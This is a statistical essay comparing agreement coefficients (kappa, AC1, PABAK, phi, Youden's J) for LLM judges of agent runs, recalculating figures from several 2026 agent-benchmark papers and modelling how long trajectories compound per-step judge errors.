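The squared prevalence index lowers kappa and raises AC1, so for a given raw agreement, AC1 rises as the sample becomes more skewed, while PABAK stays the same. Vach and Gerke reach this result another way, by noting that 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two unrelated raters with pass rate m would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. Opinions differ on whether this is a flaw. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares human and model judgments of search results, lists the disagreement baseline among its reasons for choosing AC1.

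Despite the word "adjusted" in its name, PABAK does not remove the effect of class imbalance on raw agreement. It equals the kappa that would result if passes and failures were balanced and raw agreement stayed the same, but raw agreement stays the same only if the judge is equally good at both classes. Part of a strict judge's raw agreement on a hard benchmark comes from the surplus of failures, and PABAK still includes that part. This is why the judge has a PABAK of 0.79 on the skewed sample but a kappa of 0.70 on a balanced one.

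### Phi and its four duplicates

Phi, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts, all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the skewed sample this is

phi = (8 × 171 − 2 × 19) / √(10 × 190 × 27 × 173) = 0.45.

Rao and Callison-Burch show that on pass/fail data, phi equals Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), provided that each rater uses both verdicts at least once. Pearson's r and the MCC reduce to the formula for phi directly. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, and ranking only two distinct values just relabels them, which doesn't affect the correlation. Kendall's tau-b counts pairs of items that the raters put in the same or opposite order, and those counts are the same products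 of cells as in phi. Reporting several of these coefficients therefore gives no more information than reporting one. The equality no longer holds once a judge can also answer "cannot assess".

Cohen's kappa adds information to phi because it falls below phi when the judge's pass rate differs from the reference's. The ratio kappa / phi equals 2√r / (1 + r), where r is the ratio of the two raters' odds of a pass. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the pass rates are 50% and 60%, kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. In the skewed sample, the pass rates are 5% and 13.5%, which is a difference of 8.5 points, but kappa is 0.06 below phi because the odds differ by a factor of three. A given gap between kappa and phi therefore reflects a smaller percentage-point difference in pass rates when passes are rare.

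The comparison also shows that little of kappa's fall comes from the judge's excess of passes. From the balanced to the skewed sample, kappa drops by 0.31, and phi, which doesn't penalize mismatched pass rates, still drops by 0.26. Madeyski and colleagues recommend phi, also called the MCC, as an unbiased measure for skewed data, but it depends on prevalence. Phi squared equals J times markedness, which is the share of the judge's pass verdicts that are correct minus the share of its fail verdicts that are wrong. J is 0.70 in both samples, but markedness falls from 0.71 to 0.28.

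In the 24 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed, those with graded scores usually reported several correlations, while those with pass/fail or pairwise verdicts reported accuracy, agreement, win rate, F1 or kappa. They classify only three of the papers as binary, and they list none that reports more than one of the coefficients that are identical on raw pass/fail verdicts. Their warning about reporting these duplicates is mathematically correct, but the survey doesn't show that the mistake is common.

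### Youden's J and precision

J is the only measure in the table that is the same for both samples, because it depends only on the judge's two error rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason to use it. On average, the difference between the pass rates a judge assigns to two agents is J times the difference between their true success rates. With a J of 0.70, a true lead of ten points appears as seven. The paper recommends reporting balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, because it looks like ordinary accuracy and ranks judges in the same order as J.

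They object to kappa for an unusual reason. They argue that kappa measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, whereas a benchmark needs accuracy against the truth, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This argument is persuasive to the extent that the reference labels are correct.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios in which they used each metric to choose, from three judges, the one that would rank five models best. Balanced accuracy identified the right judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw accuracy and 62% for F1. However, they drew the judges' error rates at random from the entire range, which includes judges worse than a coin toss, and they did not test kappa or phi.

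One of their real cases suggests that the comparison would have been closer. On 1,000 responses with 8.3% violations, judge A has a J of 0.61 and judge B a J of 0.49, so they conclude that A is better. Their counts give a kappa of 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, and a phi of 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B. Judge A preserves more of the true difference between two models, but it also flags more clean responses, which adds noise. When two models have similar violation rates, the number of responses needed to tell them apart is proportional to 1 / phi², so the two judges would need about the same number.

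Precision, the share of the judge's passes that are correct, falls from 0.89 to 0.30 in the invented example. Collot and colleagues reject it for choosing judges because it depends heavily on prevalence and changes if one treats failures as the positive class. It is still the right measure for someone who plans to use the runs the judge passed, for instance as training data.

### The case against kappa

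Critics of kappa consider its fall on skewed samples an artefact of the chance term. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, make this argument most directly in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. Two people guessing between two categories agree half the time, they argue, so chance agreement should never exceed 50%, but kappa's chance term can reach 100%. In the skewed sample it is 82.9%, which would make sense if the judge had assigned verdicts at random, but a judge that reads each trajectory doesn't do that.

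This view has become common in work on language models. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tests whether judges favour answers decorated with citations. Two people first labelled the pairs of answers, and the paper reports their agreement using PABAK and AC1 "instead of Cohen's kappa", on the grounds that kappa collapses when labels are skewed. In one set of 200 pairs, the annotators agreed on 184, both choosing "equivalent" for 183 of them. PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.92. If every disagreement was between "equivalent" and some other label, kappa would be about 0.1 at most.

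The two high figures alone do not show that the annotators agreed on a difference only once. In another of the paper's sets, they agreed on all 100 pairs, 91 of which received the same label. Kappa would be 1 there, so the skew did not justify omitting it.

*RupeeBias* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason. Its validators approved nearly all of a set of translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and the paper calls the resulting PABAK values "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Vach and Gerke object to using that scale for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, agree that applying the scale to AC1 is inappropriate. The same objection applies to PABAK. For the left eyes in the study by Kowalska and colleagues, kappa is 0.18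 and PABAK is 0.77, so the scale would label the same ratings "slight" agreement using kappa and "substantial" agreement using PABAK.

### A judge that fails every run

The program that fails every run is a simple test of these coefficients. Its J and kappa are both zero, but its AC1 is 0.95 and its PABAK is 0.90. The working judge scores lower on the same benchmark, with an AC1 of 0.87 and a PABAK of 0.79, so a team that chose between the two by either coefficient would choose the program. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend over all the others, has the same defect, at 0.95 for the program and 0.88 for the working judge. Phi is undefined for the program because its denominator is zero, which at least alerts the reader to a problem.

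Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which language models screened articles for a medical review. One model, gemma:7b, rejected all 4,496 articles it classified, including the 172 relevant ones, and was right 96.2% of the time. Another, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of the relevant articles but wrongly accepted 281 others. Calculated from the published counts, gemma:7b scores higher than llama3.1:8b on both AC1 (0.96 against 0.91) and PABAK (0.92 against 0.84). Its kappa is lower, at zero against 0.27.

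*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) nevertheless uses AC1 for the same kind of task, arguing that any mistakes would make kappa fall close to zero. It also reports the share of relevant studies that each model misses, which would make the failure of a model like gemma:7b immediately obvious.

The evidence that Wongpakaran and colleagues offer for AC1 has the same problem. Pairs of clinicians interviewed patients for personality disorders, and in four comparisons kappa was zero while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. The paper's tables show that in all four, one clinician had diagnosed nobody with the disorder. Each comparison had eight or ten patients and one disagreement, which is too little data for a kappa of zero to prove that the clinicians were bad at the task. An AC1 of 0.89 is also no evidence that they could recognise the disorder.

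AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as possible. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of items and never agree on a "no". Their raw agreement is 80%, the lowest those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, has a table in which two radiologists each mark five of 200 X-rays as abnormal, but never the same one. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, and AC1 is also 0.95.

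### What the defence of kappa gets right

Kappa's defenders conclude that its fall is appropriate. Vach and Gerke argue that high agreement is easier to reach when most items belong to one class, so any reasonable measure has to take prevalence into account. On this view, a skewed sample contains little evidence that a rater can tell the classes apart, and a low kappa correctly reflects that.

This argument is right that the skewed sample contains little evidence about the judge's sensitivity, which rests on ten runs, so changing one verdict among them would move J by 0.10. But a shortage of evidence should widen the uncertainty around an estimate, not lower the estimate. If the sample contained 200 million runs with the same proportions, J would be known almost exactly and kappa would still be 0.39, so thin evidence cannot explain the low value. *Reliability without Validity* makes a related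 mistake when it treats the gap between raw agreement and kappa as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. For the invented judge, that gap more than triples between the two samples, although the judge discriminates equally well in both.

The fall in kappa does reflect a real change, because the judge's verdicts are less useful on these runs. Phi gives a rough measure of the loss. To detect a small difference between two agents that each succeed about half the time, a benchmark with this judge needs about twice as many runs as one with a perfect judge. When the agents succeed about 5% of the time, it needs five times as many. AC1 and PABAK both rise between the first case and the second, even though the judge is the same and the benchmark has become much less informative. The critics are right that a fall in kappa need not mean a worse judge, but they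 should not replace it with coefficients that hide this loss of information.

### Choosing a measure

J, together with the sensitivity and specificity behind it, is the best measure for comparing judges tested on different mixes of runs. It carries over from one benchmark to another only if the judge's error rates do too. Phi is more useful for measuring how well a judge's verdicts correlate with the truth on one particular benchmark, and precision for deciding how far to trust an individual pass. Kappa is close to phi, but lower when the judge's pass rate differs from the reference's. It suits its original purpose of comparing two raters when neither is the standard. PABAK and raw agreement both measure how often the verdicts match. AC1 does too if one accepts that lopsided verdicts are a sign of confidence, but a table of counts cannot confirm that assumption.

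Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting PABAK and the two indices alongside kappa to help interpret it. They also report agreement separately for each class, an idea that goes back to Cicchetti and Feinstein. Positive agreement, which equals the F1 score, is twice the number of joint passes divided by the sum of that doubled number and all disagreements. In the skewed sample, agreement is 43% for passes and 94% for failures. Reporting both percentages shows that the low agreement is on passes, which no single coefficient can show.

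All of these measures also ignore how serious each kind of error is. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a screening task with 9,695 software-engineering articles and found that the model with the best accuracy missed 63% of the relevant ones, while the model with the best MCC missed 44%. When they counted each missed article as heavily as ten false alarms, a model that missed 6% came out best.

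## Low kappas in published evaluations, recalculated

When a paper reports high raw agreement and a low kappa, its authors often blame skewed labels. Readers can test that explanation if the paper gives enough figures to recover the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Those two values give Youden's J, which is the kappa the same judge would get on balanced labels. If skew is the problem, J should be much higher than the published kappa.

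Three agent papers from 2026 give this explanation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that act on photos and screenshots, and uses one judge for the agent and another for the simulated user. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares a judge with a fixed rule for detecting unsupported answers. Jang and colleagues (2026) apply the explanation to their judge's verdicts on the iOSWorld criteria. The J values below are recalculated from the published figures.

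| Judge | Compared with | Positive labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User judge | one person | 90% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Agent judge | majority of three people | 44% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Grounding judge | a fixed rule | 21% | 78% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Whole-trajectory judge, criteria | people | 67% | 86% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Per-step judge, criteria | people | 67% | 81% | 0.51 | 0.45 |

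Skew noticeably lowers only the user judge's kappa, which would still be poor without it.

### A judge that misses most of the rare failures

In MM-ToolSandBox, GPT-5.4 plays a user who sends images over several turns, and the agent can use 511 tools. The simulated user can also make mistakes, such as forgetting to send an image or contradicting its instructions, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet grades each run twice, once for the agent's work and once for the simulated user's behaviour. To check the verdicts on the simulated user, Ma and colleagues had one annotator label 100 runs.

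| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: pass | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Reference: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 73.2%, just below the observed 77%, so kappa is only 0.14. The judge detects only 4 of the 10 failures (specificity 40%) and rejects 17 of the 90 acceptable runs (sensitivity 81%), which gives a J of 0.21. Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures, but the judge is weak at any prevalence: if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, kappa would peak at 0.22, when 64% of runs were acceptable.

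A sample with 90% passes can greatly lower even a better judge's kappa. The agent judge accepts 32 of 44 true passes and rejects 54 of 56 true failures. At those rates, its kappa would fall from 0.71 to 0.33 on a sample with 90% passes. Its raw agreement would be 75%, slightly below the user judge's 77%, even though the agent judge is far better at telling good runs from bad. On the agent judge's sample, the user judge's kappa would rise only from 0.14 to 0.20.

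The estimate of the user judge's specificity is imprecise because it rests on ten failed runs, giving an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. A judge that flagged 21 of the 100 runs as failures at random would catch at least four of the ten actual failures about one time in eight, so the sample is weak evidence that the user judge can recognise failures at all. Even if its specificity were 74%, its J would be 0.55, still below the agent judge's 0.69.

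Different standards may explain some of the disagreements. The annotator's lenient rubric allowed mildly unnatural messages and let the user give up early after an apparent agent error, while the judge had to fail any run that missed one of four criteria. This difference could account for many of the 17 rejected runs, but a stricter judge should also have caught more of the real failures, and this one missed six of the ten.

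This weakness matters because Ma and colleagues use the judge for a robustness check. They drop every run in which the judge rated the simulated user's behaviour as a failure, and report that the ranking of agents stays the same. In the labelled sample, the same filter would remove 17 acceptable runs and 4 real failures, reducing the share of failures only from 10% to 7.6%. Bad user behaviour might therefore still distort a ranking that doesn't change after filtering. The annotator's finding that 90 of 100 simulated users behaved acceptably is more reassuring.

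For the agent verdicts, the labels are balanced enough to read kappa almost directly as J. Four models judged the same 100 runs:

| Judge model | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 18% of failures | 7% of passes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4% of failures | 27% of passes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 16% of failures | 16% of passes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
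| GPT-5.4 | 4% of failures | 41% of passes | 0.58 | 0.56 |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest kappa because it rejects 41% of the successful runs, and skew doesn't explain that. The ranking of the top judges, however, depends on the share of runs that succeed. The weakest agent succeeds on about 12% of tasks, and at that prevalence Qwen's kappa would fall to 0.49 while Sonnet's would be 0.69. Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet as their main judge because it passes few failed runs.

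### Raters with different verdict rates

Elkoussy and Perez asked agents where a given function or class is defined in a Python code repository. The agents could list directories and read files. A deterministic rule marked an answer as grounded if every file path, function and identifier in it appeared in the contents of a file the agent had opened. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the trajectory and the answer, and decided whether the trajectory supported every factual claim in the answer. It judged each run five times, and the majority verdict was used.

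The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.09. The rule labeled 20.9% of answers as grounded, and the judge labeled 6.4%. The paper attributes the low kappa to class imbalance. It also concludes from the two rates that the judge treats the rule as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for grounding.

These figures are enough to rebuild the whole table. If x is the share of answers that both called grounded, the share that both called ungrounded is 1 − 0.209 − 0.064 + x. The two shares add up to 0.776, so x is about 2.5%. If the verdicts were unrelated, x would be 1.3%.

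If satisfying the rule were necessary, every answer the judge called grounded would satisfy it. Only 38% of them do, or about 47 of 123, so the "necessary" half of the paper's conclusion is wrong.

The difference in verdict rates does put a ceiling on kappa. The best possible case is that the rule accepts every answer the judge accepts. The two would still disagree on 20.9 − 6.4 = 14.5% of answers, so raw agreement could not exceed 85.5%. Chance agreement is 75.4%, which makes the highest possible kappa (0.855 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.41. For any two verdict rates,

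highest kappa = 2 / (1 + r),

where r is the higher odds of a positive verdict divided by the lower. Here the odds are 0.264 and 0.068, so r is 3.9. The ceiling depends on skew as well as on the gap: two raters 14.5 points apart but centred on 50% could reach 0.72.

Class imbalance explains the fairly high raw agreement but not the published kappa of 0.09, which is far below even the lower ceiling. With the rule as the reference, the judge accepts 11.7% of grounded answers and 5.0% of ungrounded ones, so J is 0.07, and balanced labels would give a slightly lower kappa than the published one. With the judge as the reference, J is 0.19, and no mix of answers would raise kappa above 0.20.

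The results for individual agents confirm this. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rule labelled about half the answers grounded, so the labels were nearly balanced. Agreement was 53.9% under the default prompt, which limits kappa to at most 0.11 whatever the judge's verdict rate. Under a stricter prompt, with an instruction to refuse when evidence was lacking, agreement was 48.0% and kappa can be at most 0.05. For the two larger agents, agreement under the default prompt was about 98%, because both graders labelled nearly every answer ungrounded. The paper's appendix describes this pattern and identifies Qwen3.5-9B as the main source of the low kappa, which is a better explanation than the one in the main text.

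The low kappa doesn't prove that the judge is bad, because the rule isn't ground truth and the two use different definitions. The judge's prompt accepts evidence from any tool result, but the rule doesn't count directory listings. An answer that names a file the agent saw in a listing but never opened can therefore pass the judge and fail the rule. If the agent opens the wrong file and gives its path as the answer, the answer passes the rule because the path is in the trajectory, but the judge may fail it because the function isn't in that file.

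Refusals also pass the rule automatically because they contain nothing to check. Under the strict prompt, 92% of the Qwen3.5-397B answers that the rule marked as grounded were refusals. But strict-prompt refusals can't explain most of the disagreement, because across all three agents they make up about 4% of the trajectories, while the rule accepted but the judge rejected 18%. Only human labels for a sample of the disagreements could show which grader was right more often.

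The ceiling helps to show whether mismatched rates could account for a low kappa, but dividing kappa by it hides the errors of a judge that passes too few runs. Jang and colleagues also tried the full-size GPT-5.4 as a judge on 128 runs and got a kappa of 0.51. The ceiling for its verdict rates is 0.54, so its kappa is 94% of the maximum. Yet it rejected 27 of the 52 runs that people had passed, and a benchmark that used it would have reported a success rate of 20% instead of 41%.

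### Blaming a two-thirds majority

In iOSWorld, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini has a kappa of 0.77 on whole tasks and 0.69 on individual criteria. People marked 67% of the criteria as met, and Jang and colleagues attribute the lower value to this imbalance, which they argue inflates chance agreement and makes kappa "mechanically lower". They recommend accuracy and F1 as easier to interpret.

A two-thirds majority of positive labels is too small to lower kappa much. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both classes would have a kappa of 0.80 with balanced labels and 0.78 with 67% positive labels. The actual judge's kappa is 0.69, and with the same error rates it would also be 0.69 on a balanced sample. If the criteria had the same mix as the tasks, with 41% positive, kappa would be 0.66 and the gap between the criterion and task levels would be wider.

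The judge is less accurate on criteria than on whole tasks, especially when the criteria are unmet. On whole tasks it made 14 errors in 128 runs: 6 wrong passes and 8 wrong failures. (One table in the paper gives the human pass rate as 35.2%, or 45 runs, but the published kappa, F1 and error counts all require 52.) It passed 8% of the failed runs but accepted 22% of the unmet criteria. Its errors also varied by type of criterion. It made none on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but was wrong on 15% of those about what the agent reported.

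The per-step judge, which accepts a criterion if any single step seems to meet it, shows why accuracy and F1 are poor substitutes for kappa. Its 81% accuracy implies that it wrongly rejected only about 20 criteria, but it wrongly accepted 188.

| Criteria, n = 1,094 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory judge | 91% | 78% | 86% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
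| Per-step judge | 97% | 48% | 81% | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Program that accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The per-step judge accepts more than half of the unmet criteria, but its F1 is only 0.03 lower. The 67% majority raises this judge's kappa from 0.45 to 0.51 because it grades the more common class better. On whole tasks its kappa is 0.61, and Jang and colleagues were right to prefer the whole-trajectory version.

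The paper also checks the whole-trajectory judge on 32 runs each from two other agents, where kappa was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash. It attributes the Gemini result partly to the small sample, but a small sample makes kappa less certain without systematically lowering it. The labels weren't skewed either, since people passed 47% of the Gemini runs. The published rates imply that the judge rejected 5 of 15 successful runs and passed 3 of 17 failed ones, which gives a J of 0.49. The judge may be worse at grading Gemini's runs, or the result may be due to chance.

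### A gap created mostly by ties

The largest set of low kappas comes from judgments of chatbot answers, not agent trajectories. *Reliability without Validity* tests 21 judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On MT-Bench, where people and judges pick answer A, answer B or a tie, raw agreement is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge.

If the paper's 85% agreement and kappa of about 0.48 come from the same items, the labels can't have been balanced. With balanced human labels, chance agreement is 50% for two categories and 33% for three, however the judge distributes its own labels. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.70 or 0.78, respectively. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%.

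The two measures apparently cover different items. The paper's raw agreement, labeled exact match, excludes every comparison that people called a tie. Its definition of kappa does not exclude them, and the discussion treats MT-Bench as a balanced set of three labels. If a third of the labels are ties, a kappa of 0.48 implies 65% agreement over all comparisons. A judge that matches people on 85% of the clear preferences would then match them on only about a quarter of the ties.

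The other two benchmarks in the study support this reading. With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so raw agreement exceeds kappa by the disagreement rate. The table compares this predicted gap with the average gap over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Mean exact match | Predicted gap | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |
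| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |

The prediction is within three points for RewardBench and JudgeBench, where judges only have to pick the better answer. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance would account for less than half of the published gap, and the rest comes from comparing two different sets of items. The judges' difficulty with ties is a weakness if a benchmark counts ties in its scores, but it matters much less if the benchmark uses only clear preferences.

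*Reliability without Validity* gives a different explanation: "Balanced label distributions raise expected-by-chance agreement". But for raters with similar verdict rates, chance agreement falls as the labels become more balanced. The gap is small on RewardBench because the judges make few errors there. Label imbalance can't be the reason, because the study balanced the labels by randomising which answer came first.

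The standard RewardBench loader always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is "A" for every item. With only one label in the reference, kappa is zero for every judge, whether it picks the better answer 95% of the time or 60%. With the order randomised, the 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90 on the same pairs of answers. Skew accounts for the entire difference, and shuffling the answers removed it. The designers of an agent benchmark can't balance successes and failures by shuffling, because the proportion of each depends on how hard the tasks are for the agents.

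## How longer trajectories change the mix of verdicts and multiply small errors

The length of a run affects kappa in two ways, even if the judge reads every step equally carefully. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which changes the mix of verdicts. A verdict on a whole run also combines verdicts on its steps, so a small error rate per step can become a large one per run. Judges also misread long records, which adds further errors.

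### Success rates on longer tasks

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 1,600 office tasks, such as correcting a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. A run succeeds only if the output passes every check and the agent has left all other files unchanged. A language model grades only the emails and notes, which make up about a tenth of the checks, so judge errors have little effect on the results. The table shows success rates for four of the models, grouped by the number of actions in the reference solution.

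| Agent | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 52.1% | 43.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.8% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 15.5% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

For each of the nine models, the success rate falls by the same amount with every extra action, to within a tenth of a point. Raw success rates on a few hundred tasks would be less regular, so these values probably come from a fitted line. They are good evidence of the trend but not of its exact shape.

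For the judge in the earlier worked example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, longer tasks lower kappa only when the agent's success rate is already well below one half. If that judge graded these runs, its raw agreement on Gemini's would rise from 84% on the shortest tasks to 86% on the longest, and its kappa would rise from 0.68 to 0.70. On EuroLLM's runs, raw agreement would rise by one point to 89.5%, but kappa would fall from 0.61 to 0.39.

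### Hard tasks and wandering agents

The length of an actual run, unlike that of a reference solution, depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent may repeat itself or continue long after it has gone wrong. Jang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.5 had to set an alarm for 6:45. It reached the right screen by the fifth step, then made the same downward swipe 38 times in a row and never set the time. Two other agents completed the task in 25 steps.

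On the WorldBench tasks it completed, EuroLLM took 19.5 actions on average, compared with 8.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reference solutions average 3.3. EuroLLM reached the 30-step limit on 58% of tasks, and Gemini on 10%. When Ranaldi and colleagues grouped runs by the number of actions the agent took, success generally fell as runs got longer, most sharply beyond the usual length of a successful run. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps raised success rates by at most 1.9 percentage points for the six models they tested, because the agents spent the additional steps rereading files and making unproductive edits.

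Many studies find that failed runs are longer. In *ReCast* (2026), a collection of 2,540 runs, failures average 25.9 steps and successes 17.2. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs of three coding agents were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. We can't tell from these averages whether failed runs are longer because the agent wandered or because the task was harder, since agents fail more often on tasks that need more steps.

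*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzes 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. To control for differences between tasks, the paper also compares successes and failures within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In that comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs.

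The reversal shows that task difficulty explains much of the usual pattern, but it doesn't rule out wandering. Within a task, stronger agents produce a disproportionate share of the successes, and they tend to read more code before editing and test more afterwards, which lengthens their runs. Isolating wandering would require successes and failures by the same agent on the same task, but each agent in this dataset attempted each task only once.

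Other evidence suggests that much of a failed run can follow the mistake that caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps and estimates the chance of success at different points by restarting the agent from each one. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in four runs it came within the first five steps. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install research software, finds that agents spend more time on repeated installation attempts in failed runs than in successful ones.

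If a run continues for another 50 steps, a judge that checks every step gets 50 more chances to find something wrong. This makes the judge more likely to fail the run, which is the right verdict if the agent failed the task but a false alarm if it succeeded.

### A run verdict built from step verdicts

To see how large this effect can be, suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing a violation, such as an edit to a file the user wanted left alone, and a run should pass only if it contains none. The judge flags 90% of steps with violations and 0.5% of clean steps, and it fails a run if it flags any step. Assume that violations and the judge's errors are independent across steps.

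On a single step, there are three probabilities to work out:

- The step is clean with probability 0.99.
- The step is clean and the judge leaves it unflagged with probability 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505.
- The judge leaves the step unflagged, whether or not it is clean, with probability 0.98505 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.98605. The added term is for missed violations.

A run of n steps passes only if the same thing happens n times. The share of runs that should pass is therefore p = 0.99ⁿ, the share that the judge passes is q = 0.98605ⁿ, and the share that both pass is a = 0.98505ⁿ. Both fail a share 1 − p − q + a, so

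raw agreement = 1 − p − q + 2a.

At 100 steps, p is 36.6%, q is 24.5% and a is 22.2%. Raw agreement is 1 − 0.366 − 0.245 + 0.443 = 83.2%. Chance agreement is 0.366 × 0.245 + 0.634 × 0.755 = 56.8%, so kappa is (0.832 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.61. The same calculation for other lengths gives the following results.

| Steps | Runs that should pass | Runs the judge passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw agreement | Kappa |
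|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 90.0% | 0.90 | 99.4% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 90.8% | 0.86 | 94.7% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 24.5% | 60.6% | 96.3% | 0.57 | 83.2% | 0.61 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 22.2% | 99.6% | 0.22 | 95.8% | 0.33 |

Raw agreement falls to 82.7% at about 80 steps and then climbs, while kappa keeps falling. Between 100 and 300 steps, raw agreement rises by nearly 13 points and kappa drops by almost half.

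The low kappa at 300 steps mostly reflects real errors by the judge, rather than the kappa paradox, in which rare passes lower kappa. By this length, 95% of runs contain a violation and the judge fails nearly all of them, so raw agreement is high. A program that failed every run would score 95.1%. But the judge passes only 22% of the runs that should pass, because it has to get through 300 clean steps without a false alarm, and 0.995³⁰⁰ is 0.22. Kappa is higher than J at this length, so balancing the labels would lower it to 0.22.

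False alarms cause almost all of the loss in kappa. If the judge caught every violation but still flagged 0.5% of clean steps, kappa at 300 steps would be 0.35 rather than 0.33. If it raised no false alarms but missed a tenth of violations, kappa would be 0.84. To pass 90% of good 300-step runs, the judge could flag only about one clean step in 2,850.

The errors also distort the benchmark score. At 100 steps, the judge would mark 24.5% of runs as free of violations, when the true figure is 36.6%. At 300 steps, it would mark 1.5% instead of 4.9%.

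### Other rules for combining steps

Which errors multiply depends on the rule that combines step verdicts into a run verdict. In the model, one flag fails the run, so false alarms multiply. The per-step judge from Jang and colleagues accepts a criterion if any step seems to meet it, so its wrong acceptances multiply. It accepted 52% of unmet criteria. In a run that used all 50 steps, an independent error rate of only 1.5% per step would be enough to produce that result. The judge's average rubric score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human graders.

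*OSWorld-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 82.0 as a judge of steps, 94.1 on subgoals and 93.0 on tasks. These scores measure different things, so the higher subgoal and task scores don't show that step errors average out. The step score averages four kinds of label. Two of them, whether a subgoal was feasible and whether a step made progress, lower the average, while the score for whether a step completed a subgoal is 94.3. The subgoal score is the share of subgoals whose final status the judge gets right. The task score is based on the error in the *percentage* of subgoals completed, so wrongly accepting one subgoal and wrongly rejecting another cancel out.

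Errors would not cancel out this way under a stricter task verdict. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro have 9.2 subgoals on average. If the judge is right about 94.1% of them and its errors are independent, it gets every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks. This matters because the benchmark also reports how often agents complete all the subgoals of a task. But some errors would not change whether a task counts as complete. For example, a task with two unmet subgoals still fails if the judge wrongly accepts one of them.

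### When errors are correlated

Real steps are not independent. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which labels the steps of 1,000 runs, finds that failed runs have a higher proportion of wrong steps than successful runs. A judge's mistakes can also cluster. If it misunderstands one of the user's rules, it may flag every step the rule applies to. The table changes one of the model's assumptions at a time, for runs of 300 steps, and keeps the average error rates per step the same.

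| Assumption | Runs that should pass | Sensitivity | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 4.9% | 22% | 95.8% | 0.33 |
| All false alarms fall in 10% of runs | 4.9% | 90% | 97.9% | 0.80 |
| All violations fall in 20% of runs | 80.0% | 22% | 37.8% | 0.10 |

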